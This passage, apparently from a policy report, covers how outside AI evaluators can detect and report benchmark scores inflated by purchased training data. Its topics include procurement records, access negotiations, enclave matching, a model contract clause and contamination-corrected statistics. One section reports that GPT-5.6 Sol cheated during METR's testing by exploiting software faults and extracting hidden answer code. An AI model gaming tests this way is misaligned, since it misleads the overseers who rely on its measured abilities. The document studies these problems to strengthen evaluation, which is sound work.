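| Overlap figures, as Zhang and colleagues propose | Probably not, if the search looks for shared words | The public | Yes, with the developer's own score |
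| Release of all training data | Yes | The public | Yes, if released with the model |
| Item-level results | No, though an uneven purchase might leave a pattern | The public | Only after testing |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | No | The public | Often too late, since it appears once a year |
| EU public summary | No, only that the developer uses some private text | The public | Yes, at release |
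| EU technical documentation | Possibly, but not the link with the benchmark | The AI Office | Only if the Office asks early enough |
| AB 2013, with one answer for all data | No, only that the developer buys some data | The public | Yes, at release |
| AB 2013, with an answer for each dataset | Yes, but not the link with the benchmark | The public | Yes, at release |
| AB 412, if it becomes law | No, because the questions copy nobody's work | Copyright owners who ask | No |
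| The eight-field form | Yes, including the link with the benchmark | Evaluators or the public | Yes, if it arrives before testing |

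## Negotiating access to procurement records

Procurement records are the contracts, specifications, orders, delivery lists and invoices for bought data. If a developer left a purchase off the eight-field form, the order would show the omission. An evaluator can ask for the records, but a refusal is hard to interpret because a developer with nothing to hide may refuse in order to protect its vendors. A request made after a surprisingly high score also looks like an accusation. Neither problem arises if the evaluation contract gives the evaluator a right to the records before testing starts, but developers have several reasons not to grant one.

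### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The vendor, the date, any exclusivity and any promise of secrecy | What the developer ordered later, if the contract sets only general terms |
| Specification | The subject, format and difficulty the developer wanted, and any benchmark it named | Whether the vendor delivered that |
| Order | The number of items, the price and the due date | Whether the items arrived |
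| Delivery list | The files that arrived, and when | Who wrote the items, if the vendor used subcontractors |
| Invoice | What the vendor charged | Usually, what the items contained |

The specification is likely to be the most useful of these because it describes what the developer wanted. It may not name a benchmark that the developer used to choose the material, so the evaluator should also ask for the results of any trials on samples. Those results may be in a researcher's notes instead of the purchasing file.

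Invoices contain little detail about the data, but they help show whether the file is complete. If the accounts list 31 payments to data vendors but the developer has produced papers for only 30, one set is missing.

Even complete procurement records cannot show whether the developer used the data, how its staff altered it or what data they made themselves. For example, a vendor might deliver 5,000 chemistry questions. The developer's staff discard 400 and add two reworded versions of each of the rest, for a total of 13,800 items. They also write 2,000 questions of their own with a chatbot's help. A trial run on the 13,800 items goes badly, so the developer trains the released model only on the 2,000. The procurement records would lead an evaluator to the vendor's 5,000 questions but would contain nothing about the 2,000 used to train the released model.

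The evaluator has to match the procurement records to a training log, which lists the files used in each training run, the stage and the number of passes. The delivery list identifies a purchased file, a preparation record links it to the altered version, and the log shows which run, and so which model, used that version. Because people rename files, it is more reliable to match them by hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents, as long as the preparation record gives each file's hash before and after any alteration. Some developers may not have a complete trail, in which case the evaluator can only report where it ends.

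### What evaluators have seen so far

Outside evaluators have gained substantial access since 2025, mostly to models and the systems that monitor them. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading developers' models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and had the company answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. *Progress Report* does not state whether the checklist covered training data. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later confirmed on LessWrong that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and further details, and said that no redaction changed METR's conclusions or tone.

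A checklist like this would be a natural place to ask about purchases, but the wording of the question matters. A developer that had bought 5,000 tasks in the style of METR's could truthfully say that it had not trained on METR's tasks. Readers need to see the question to know how much the answer rules out.

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists everything OpenAI provided: the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the software around it, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The list contains no training data or purchase records. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR had an informal understanding that they would look only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that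 depended on non-public information, and a finding that purchased questions had inflated a score would depend on such information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR has also disagreed in public with a company that gave it private material. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. After reading additional non-public documents, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

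Later in 2026, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. METR does not mention bought data in its short descriptions of this work.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out what fuller access could include. They treat model access, information about the model and testing time separately, because a developer can give a lot of one and little of another. Model access ranges from reading the model's answers to examining and retraining it. Information covers training data, the released product's settings, the developer's own test results and its safety measures, each at three levels.

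For training data, the minimal level includes the subjects that fine-tuning covered. The middle level adds proportions, such as the share of material that could help with both harmless and dangerous work. Only the comprehensive level includes the contractors who supplied human data, the methods for making synthetic data, and controlled searches of the datasets. An evaluator with comprehensive access could probably find a purchase of data that resembled a test, although the list does not mention purchase orders or specifications.

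Lack of time could be as much of an obstacle as secrecy. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Few people could test a model and trace dozens of data purchases through its training in that time.

### The dispute over publication

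In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The commitment, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), includes assessing "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

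*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) reports that the companies were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing that findings would reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators working on their premises would take what they learned to rivals. One of the two people said the parties were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators from working inside more than one developer at a time. A third person, who knew of earlier dealings, said the information a company most wants to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. All three sources are anonymous.

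Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access and that METR would publish the results. It describes training information as too commercially sensitive to publish and presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

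OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which assessors may receive training data where their work requires it. Apollo's access was to include relevant training data and records of changes made during training. Its task is to find out whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, so it might never need to examine a purchase of chemistry data.

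Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the same view among safety researchers. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's access, perhaps too much for it to reach a finding.

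The pilots have publication terms that would suit procurement records. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI may redact intellectual property, but Transluce will report what it asked to see, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency".

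Apollo also agreed not to publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a question set had followed a named benchmark, an evaluator under this rule would probably need the specification before publishing this.

### Reasons to ask for the records

The most obvious use of procurement records is to correct or qualify a high score, but evaluators could also use them to decide what to test. In his conference talk, Cai says Anthropic bought cybersecurity data in January and biological data in March and April, and that related products followed about two to three months later. If purchases regularly come before new abilities, an evaluator who saw the biology order in April would have time to prepare a biology test before the release. The evidence for this pattern is weak. Cai names no documents,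 he has not established a causal link according to the published account of the talk, and Anthropic had announced work in the life sciences earlier. But an order would be a useful hint even if it led to nothing, because following it up would take only one more test.

The records could also show that the developer is mistaken about what it bought. Cai alleges that vendors routinely pass off purpose-written exercises as records of real work. If a developer believed its vendor, it might tell an evaluator in good faith that it had bought ordinary office files when it had bought something much closer to a test. A delivery list and a sample of the items would give the evaluator a chance to notice the mistake.

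Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly for having evaluators work inside a developer. It points out that evaluators have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, whereas some serious incidents arose much earlier in development. Apollo is concerned with dangerous behaviour rather than inflated scores, but developers also buy training data months before anyone outside sees the model.

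### Reasons to refuse

Cai's claim also supports the developers' main objection. If an order shows what a company will launch in two or three months, a leaked order gives its rivals that much notice. A list of vendors could also show them where to find a rare kind of expert.

Evaluators can reduce this risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. A similar rule for purchases could limit knowledge of an order to two or three people. Some risk would remain. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

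Vendor contracts that forbid disclosure are a separate obstacle. Developers can negotiate an exception for evaluators in new contracts, but under existing ones they need the vendor's consent to disclose. A vendor whose business depends on selling near-copies of tests has little reason to consent.

The worry about staff who move to rivals is reasonable, since the same few organizations test several developers. A cool-off period, during which a person may not take a related job, would help, and OpenAI includes such periods in its protocols. A ban on working inside two developers at once would do more damage to this work, because a team that has seen only one company's orders cannot tell whether both developers bought the same question set. Under such a ban, two separate teams could each record the hashes of purchased files, and a third person could look for hashes that appear on both lists.

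Access can also make an evaluator dependent on the developer, because an evaluator that has access can lose it by criticizing. In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR relies on good relations with companies and therefore set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept access and free use of models.

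Finally, an evaluator might not need the records if the tests were better. In its playbook, OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks and to check whether a model reproduces details of a task before solving it. It does not call on developers to disclose what they trained on. New tasks prevent a model from benefiting from purchased copies of old ones, and procurement records cannot replace them. But neither precaution detects whether a model was trained on similar tasks in the same format.

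For a routine comparison of models, varied new tests are probably more useful than a right to inspect contracts, which could take weeks to use. Inspection becomes more important when a government or a large customer will act on a broad claim, or when the evaluator is about to report that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Missing a purchase could then do real harm, so the evaluator should at least insist on seeing the specifications and having the purchased items searched. Developers may reasonably answer that evaluators have more urgent things to do inside their offices. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on those agents, and model alignment, and does not list purchases among these priorities.

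### What a financial auditor can demand

A financial auditor also relies on evidence held by the company under examination, but does not have to negotiate for it. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor access to its books at all times and lets the auditor demand explanations from its staff. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the auditor a seriously false answer commits a crime. An auditor who leaves a listed company must state the reasons, so the company cannot remove an auditor without explanation. METR's pilot had the opposite rule, which protected the participants.

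Auditors also use confidential records without publishing them. They read contracts and payrolls, then issue a short opinion, which they qualify if something important was missing or wrong. METR's pilot adopted a small part of this practice by opening its report with a statement on whether companies had removed information important to its conclusions. An evaluator of test scores could include a similar statement about records of training data purchases.

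But no comparable law gives a private AI evaluator a right to records, and a contract is a weak substitute. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants because of their social ties to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind. Evaluators also do not yet have a professional body that can expel a member for hiding a bad result.

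Auditing data purchases also differs from auditing purchases of physical goods. Accountants can check a purchase of goods against a bank statement, the supplier's confirmation and the stock in a warehouse. Using a dataset does not deplete it, and the developer can copy it, reword it or train on it repeatedly without another payment. Even perfect procurement records would not show how much training on the data had raised an evaluation score.

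### From a signed statement to a legal order

An attestation, or signed statement, is the weakest form of access and the easiest to provide. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once gave METR one stating that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. For purchases, a developer might attest that no order for the model named the evaluator's test. The evaluator could quote this statement if it turned out to be false, but would have no records to check it against.

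Written answers to a questionnaire can cover the subjects and amounts of the data and the training stages in which it was used. The questions have to be worded so that stock phrases don't count as answers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI no credit for its description of how it acquired data for o3 and o4-mini, whose system card referred to information "that we partner with third parties to access".

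A vendor list is more useful because the evaluator can compare it with vendors' catalogues or ask a vendor to confirm an order, as auditors do with suppliers. It is less informative about vendors that sell many different products.

The developer could also search the items it bought for the evaluator's questions. This works for a public test, but the evaluator would have to give the developer a secret test, which would then no longer be secret. Sending embeddings instead of the text isn't safe either, because software can often reconstruct a short text from its embedding.

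A neutral party can solve that problem by taking both sets and comparing them. It has to be someone both sides trust, with no data vendor or developer as a client. Alternatively, both sides can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs an agreed program on encrypted files and keeps even the computer's owner from reading them. The procedure could work like this:

1. The vendor computes a hash of each delivery when it leaves, and the developer enters the same hash in its training log.
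2. The evaluator and the developer inspect the matching program and agree on its threshold.
3. Each side encrypts its file and sends it to the enclave, which proves that it is running the agreed program.
4. The program checks the hashes, so that the developer cannot quietly submit a different file.
5. It compares the questions and tells only the evaluator which test questions have a match.
6. The enclave deletes both files.

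With 100 test questions and 5,000 bought ones, the program compares 500,000 pairs, which is a small computation. Charnock and colleagues caution that these tools need to become more efficient before they can be relied on for very large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Neither limitation should be a serious problem for a single question set. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a file without revealing it. In principle, a developer could use one to show that its file contains no match.

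A developer that received the search results could still work out parts of a secret test by submitting guessed questions one at a time and seeing which were close to real ones. The developer should therefore get no results until the evaluator retires the test, and each delivery should be searched only once. The hashes don't help if the developer omits a whole delivery, so someone still has to compare the deliveries with the payments.

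An on-site inspection allows that comparison. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including document rooms, escorts, temporary accounts and a log of every file a visitor opens. The evaluator could read a random sample instead of everything, but a small sample can easily miss a false record. If a developer placed 40 orders and described one falsely, an evaluator who checked ten would find it only a quarter of the time.

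A regulator can compel a developer to produce records. The EU's AI Office can also fine a developer that gives it misleading information, but an outside evaluator may never see what the Office learns.

| Option | Who learns what about the purchases | What the developer learns about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The evaluator learns a yes or no | Little beyond its name |
| Written answers | The evaluator learns subjects, amounts and dates | Which subjects interest the evaluator |
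| Vendor list | The evaluator learns the suppliers' names and perhaps the developer's plans | Nothing more |
| Search by the developer | The evaluator learns how many questions match | Every question, if the test was secret |
| Neutral party | The neutral party reads the bought items, and the evaluator learns which test questions match | Nothing, if the neutral party keeps both the test and the result from it |
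| Secure enclave | The evaluator learns which test questions match | Nothing, if only the evaluator gets the result |
| Inspection on site | The evaluator reads records and sample items | Which records the evaluator opened |
| Regulator's order | The regulator gets copies, and the evaluator may get nothing | Whatever the order reveals |

An evaluator would get most of the useful information from written answers followed by matching in an enclave, without exposing a secret test. The evaluator could then use the right to inspect a sample on site only when the answers and the matches disagree.

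### A model clause

The evaluator could add a clause like the following to its contract. The time periods are suggestions, and a lawyer would have to adapt the wording to the country's law.

1. Scope. This clause covers material that the Developer bought, licensed, commissioned, exchanged or received free of charge, and used to train the Model or to choose between versions of it. It also covers material that the Developer's own staff wrote or generated to resemble a test named in this contract.
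2. Records. The Developer will provide specifications, orders, delivery lists, trial results and the matching entries in its training log. It may remove prices. The Evaluator may compare the list of orders with payments to data vendors on the Developer's premises.
3. Dates. The records will cover the 24 months before the Developer fixes the version under test. The Evaluator will receive them at least 20 working days before its report is due. If the Developer changes the version, it will update the records.
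4. Subcontractors. The Developer will ask each vendor who wrote the material and where the writers got it, and will pass on the answers. It will mark unknown sources as unknown. Its new vendor contracts will permit disclosure to the Evaluator.
5. Matching. An agreed neutral party or secure enclave will compare the material with the Evaluator's test. Only the Evaluator will receive the matches.
6. Publication. The Evaluator may publish the subject, approximate amount and training stage of any test-like material, and its effect on the Evaluator's conclusions. Within ten working days of receiving a draft, the Developer may remove vendors' names and the text of bought items, but not a conclusion. The Evaluator may state what the Developer removed or declined to show.
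7. False statements. A party that discovers a false or incomplete statement will tell the other within five working days. The Evaluator may publish the correction and withdraw its result, and the Developer will stop advertising that result. A knowingly false statement is a serious breach of this contract.

The publication term would be the hardest to get. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which treat information about OpenAI's suppliers as confidential and require the company's written approval before publication. The contract terms are confidential too, so a tester might not be free to say that it had asked for purchase records. The clause would have to explicitly override these terms. OpenAI has loosened its conditions since then, at least for Transluce and Apollo.

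It is fair for the developer to use the ten working days to prepare a reply, but it should not be able to extend them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September 2026, include time to fix a finding before publication. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. An inflated score is different, because the developer cannot quickly undo the training and customers may keep relying on the score in the meantime.

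The penalty for false statements is mild, since an evaluator would struggle to prove a financial loss. The developer can also decline to invite the same evaluator again. An evaluator that insists on a strict clause could lose work to one that doesn't, unless several evaluators adopt the clause together. They could add it to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

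## Reporting a score when the purchases remain unknown

Many developers will refuse a clause like that, so their evaluators will have to publish results without knowing what data the developers bought. Evaluators can still work out how much the missing information could matter. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator runs a benchmark of 500 chemistry questions on a new model, which answers 310 correctly, or 62%. The developer declines to discuss its purchases.

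### Correcting for questions the model had seen

If the evaluator knew which questions the model had seen in training, it could leave them out. Let s be the score, f the share of questions the model had seen, and h the share of those that it answered correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining questions is:

a = (s − f·h) / (1 − f)

If the model had seen 100 of the 500 questions (f = 20%) and answered 95 of them correctly (h = 95%), its other 215 correct answers came from the 400 questions it had not seen, so a is about 54%. If it had seen 200 questions and answered 190 correctly, it answered 120 of the other 300 correctly, so a is 40%. The table gives a for other values.

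| Share seen (f) | h = 80% | h = 95% | h = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| 20% | 58% | 54% | 53% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 37% |
| 60% | 35% | 13% | 5% |

An evaluator who knows nothing about f can set no useful lower limit on a, because the model could have seen 310 questions, answered them all correctly and failed the other 190. The upper limit is 62%, as long as the model did at least as well on the questions it had seen as on the others. Even a rough cap on f narrows this range a great deal. If the model had seen at most 10% of the questions, a would be between 58% and 62%.

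The formula gives the score the model would have had without the exposure only if the seen questions were about as hard as the rest. If the 100 seen questions were easy and the model would have answered 80 of them correctly anyway, its score without the exposure would have been 59%, and the correction to 54% is too large. If they were hard and it would have answered only 20 correctly, the score would have been 47%.

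Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, deal with this by also predicting whether the model would have answered each suspect question correctly without having seen it. They propose that developers plant some test questions in the training data at known rates to help estimate which questions a model has memorized. Ten planted questions can be enough to calibrate a simple detector. In their tests, detectors were almost perfect for questions that appeared 64 or more times in training but barely better than chance for questions that appeared once. The method also requires the developer to cooperate.

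*Excess Separability* (2026) warns of a similar error when evaluators compare the questions that show the strongest signs of exposure with those that show the weakest. Easy questions probably recur more often online, so a model could do better on the first group without any contamination. The paper therefore matches the two groups on difficulty, using the results of older models that cannot have seen the test.

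The formula fails in a different way when practice also helps with unseen questions in the same style. It would correct model B's 85% in the first example to 70%, but B scored only 60% on questions by other authors. Wei and colleagues treat such gains as part of what the model has learned and do not correct for them. That is reasonable for a claim about questions in the same style, but the corrected score would still overstate the model's ability in chemistry in general.

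Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, trained four models on the published wording of 100 test questions. Compared with questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. In a separate experiment with two small models, the benefit of training on 60 questions spread to the whole set of 120.

### Adding fresh questions

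With a set of fresh questions, the evaluator no longer has to guess f and h. Suppose it commissions 200 new questions of equal difficulty, and the model answers 110 of them correctly, or 55%. The gap is 7 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) = √(0.00047 + 0.00124) ≈ 0.041

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, on each side of the gap, so it runs from about −1 to 15 points. The old score could be 15 points too high, or not inflated at all. If the evaluator had used 1,000 fresh questions and the model had again scored 55%, the standard error would be √(0.00047 + 0.00025), or about 0.027, and the interval would be about 2 to 12 points. That would be good evidence that a gap exists, but not of how large it is.

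An evaluator should do this calculation before commissioning the questions. If the true gap is 7 points, the evaluator needs about 1,600 fresh questions to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

The calculation assumes that both sets are random samples from a larger pool of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls accuracy across that pool "generalized accuracy" and confirms that the simple standard error is valid for it. Asking each question several times can narrow the interval.

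*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. The guidance also cautions that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. Because overlap is a crude test, the evaluator should calculate the interval for the gap between the scores. With 1,000 fresh questions, the intervals for the two scores would be about 58–66% and 52–58%, which just touch, although the interval for the gap excludes zero.

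Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. Opoku and Banahene cite tests in which models that had not seen HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, still scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of its questions. In their own audits, they widen the interval by a stated amount to allow for such differences. If the 1,000 fresh questions could be up to 3 points harder or easier than the old ones, the interval of 2 to 12 becomes −1 to 15, the same interval that 200 questions of exactly equal difficulty would give.

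Rewording the old questions is easier than writing new ones, but it reveals less. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, comparing scores on the original and reworded questions would have shown only about 6 of the 25 points that the models gained.

### Wording for three levels of knowledge

If the developer disclosed nothing, the evaluator with 200 fresh questions could write:

> The model answered 62% of 500 chemistry benchmark questions correctly (95% interval 58–66%). The developer did not say whether it had trained the model on similar material. On 200 new questions of the same kind, the model scored 55% (48–62%). The benchmark score could be up to 15 points too high, or the 7-point difference could be due to chance. If the model practised on this kind of question, both scores may overstate its ability in other kinds of chemistry.

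If the developer signed an attestation but showed no records, the second sentence changes:

> The developer states that it placed no order naming this benchmark. The evaluator did not see records that could confirm this.

The scores and intervals stay the same, because the attestation adds no measurement. The evaluator should report exactly what the developer signed, since a paraphrase such as "the developer confirmed that the data was clean" would greatly overstate it.

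Now suppose that a neutral party compared the benchmark with the developer's purchases and found close matches for 40 questions, 38 of which the model answered correctly. The evaluator now knows that f is 8% and h is 95%, and can recalculate the score from the other 460 questions:

> The model answered 62% of 500 benchmark questions correctly. After the evaluator removed 40 questions that closely matched material the developer had bought, the model scored 59% (95% interval 55–64%). The developer also bought about 3,000 other questions in the same format, so the score may overstate the model's ability in other formats. The evaluator checked purchases over 24 months, but not material written by the developer's own staff.

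The result on fresh questions would follow as before, since the remaining 460 questions may also have benefited from the practice.

At any of these levels, "no contamination detected" is a poor summary unless the evaluator also says how much contamination the check could have missed. Opoku and Banahene found that their rule for claiming contamination would flag a ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits, so they report a range. In an audit of five open models on two benchmarks, they found no sign of an advantage from the published wording. They could rule out an advantage of more than about five points in four of the ten model-benchmark pairs, but across all ten they could rule out only advantages of more than 21 points.

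### When to withhold a headline figure

Many readers will see only the percentage, so the evaluator has to decide whether to give one. A practical test is whether a plausible amount of exposure would change the reader's decision. Suppose a laboratory will use the chemistry model only if it can answer at least half of such questions. With h at 95%, the corrected score falls below 50% once the model has seen more than about 27% of the benchmark, or 133 questions. If the records show that only 40 questions had matches, the evaluator can reasonably lead with the corrected score of 59%. If the developer disclosed nothing, the evaluator cannot rule out exposure to 133 questions, and the interval for the fresh questions also extends below 50%. The evaluator should then lead with the uncertainty and give the 62% further down, with the explanation beside it.

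There is a precedent in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the problem there was cheating during the test. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test software or broke the rules of a task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

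| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR published all three estimates but said it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It still assessed risk using other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and would not enable fully automated AI research.

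METR had been able to correct an earlier result. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts.

Purchased training data is harder to account for than cheating because it leaves no record for reviewers to examine. METR could identify suspicious attempts and recalculate the result in three ways, but an evaluator who doesn't know about a purchase can only show how the score would change under different assumptions.

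A ranking may be safer to publish than a percentage. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) supports this. But its method of detecting contamination, comparing original questions with paraphrases, can miss much of the benefit a model gets from it. An exclusive purchase would also help only one developer, so an evaluator should not assume the order is right when two models' scores are close.

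If the test measures a dangerous ability, the evaluator should still publish a high score as a warning and explain the doubt about it.

### What reporting standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Contamination appears only in the detailed checklist in an appendix, under a criterion about alternative test conditions. To comply fully, a report must state whether anyone tested for benchmark content in the training data and briefly summarize the result. Neither the main description of that criterion nor the reporting template mentions this, so someone who only filled in the template could easily leave it out. A report can also get half a point for the criterion without mentioning contamination.

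Other STREAM requirements would help with undisclosed purchases. Evaluators must report a measure of uncertainty for each score and the number of test runs. They must also state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. In the chemistry example, the evaluator could specify before testing how large a gap on fresh questions would lead it to drop the headline figure. If a report has to omit sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, which then confirms them in a public statement. An evaluator could do the same with vendors' names.

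OpenAI's May 2026 playbook asks for more detail on contamination, saying that reports should explain how the evaluator checked for it and how any confirmed cases affected the score or its interpretation. This works well for leaked questions that the evaluator has found, but it gives less guidance on a suspected undisclosed purchase that the evaluator can neither confirm nor rule out. The wording above for a developer that discloses nothing would cover that case.

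The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can raise scores. However, it discusses this as something to consider when choosing a test, and interpreting results is outside its scope.

Published reports have fallen well short of these standards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared developers' reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which did not exist when the reports were published. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No report gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. The marks cover whole criteria, so they do not show how often the reports discussed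 contamination.

The sample is small and dates from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. But some gaps were basic. All three developers used versions of the same virology test, and only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Readers of the other two reports could not tell from the score alone whether a seven-point drop on fresh questions would be more than chance variation.
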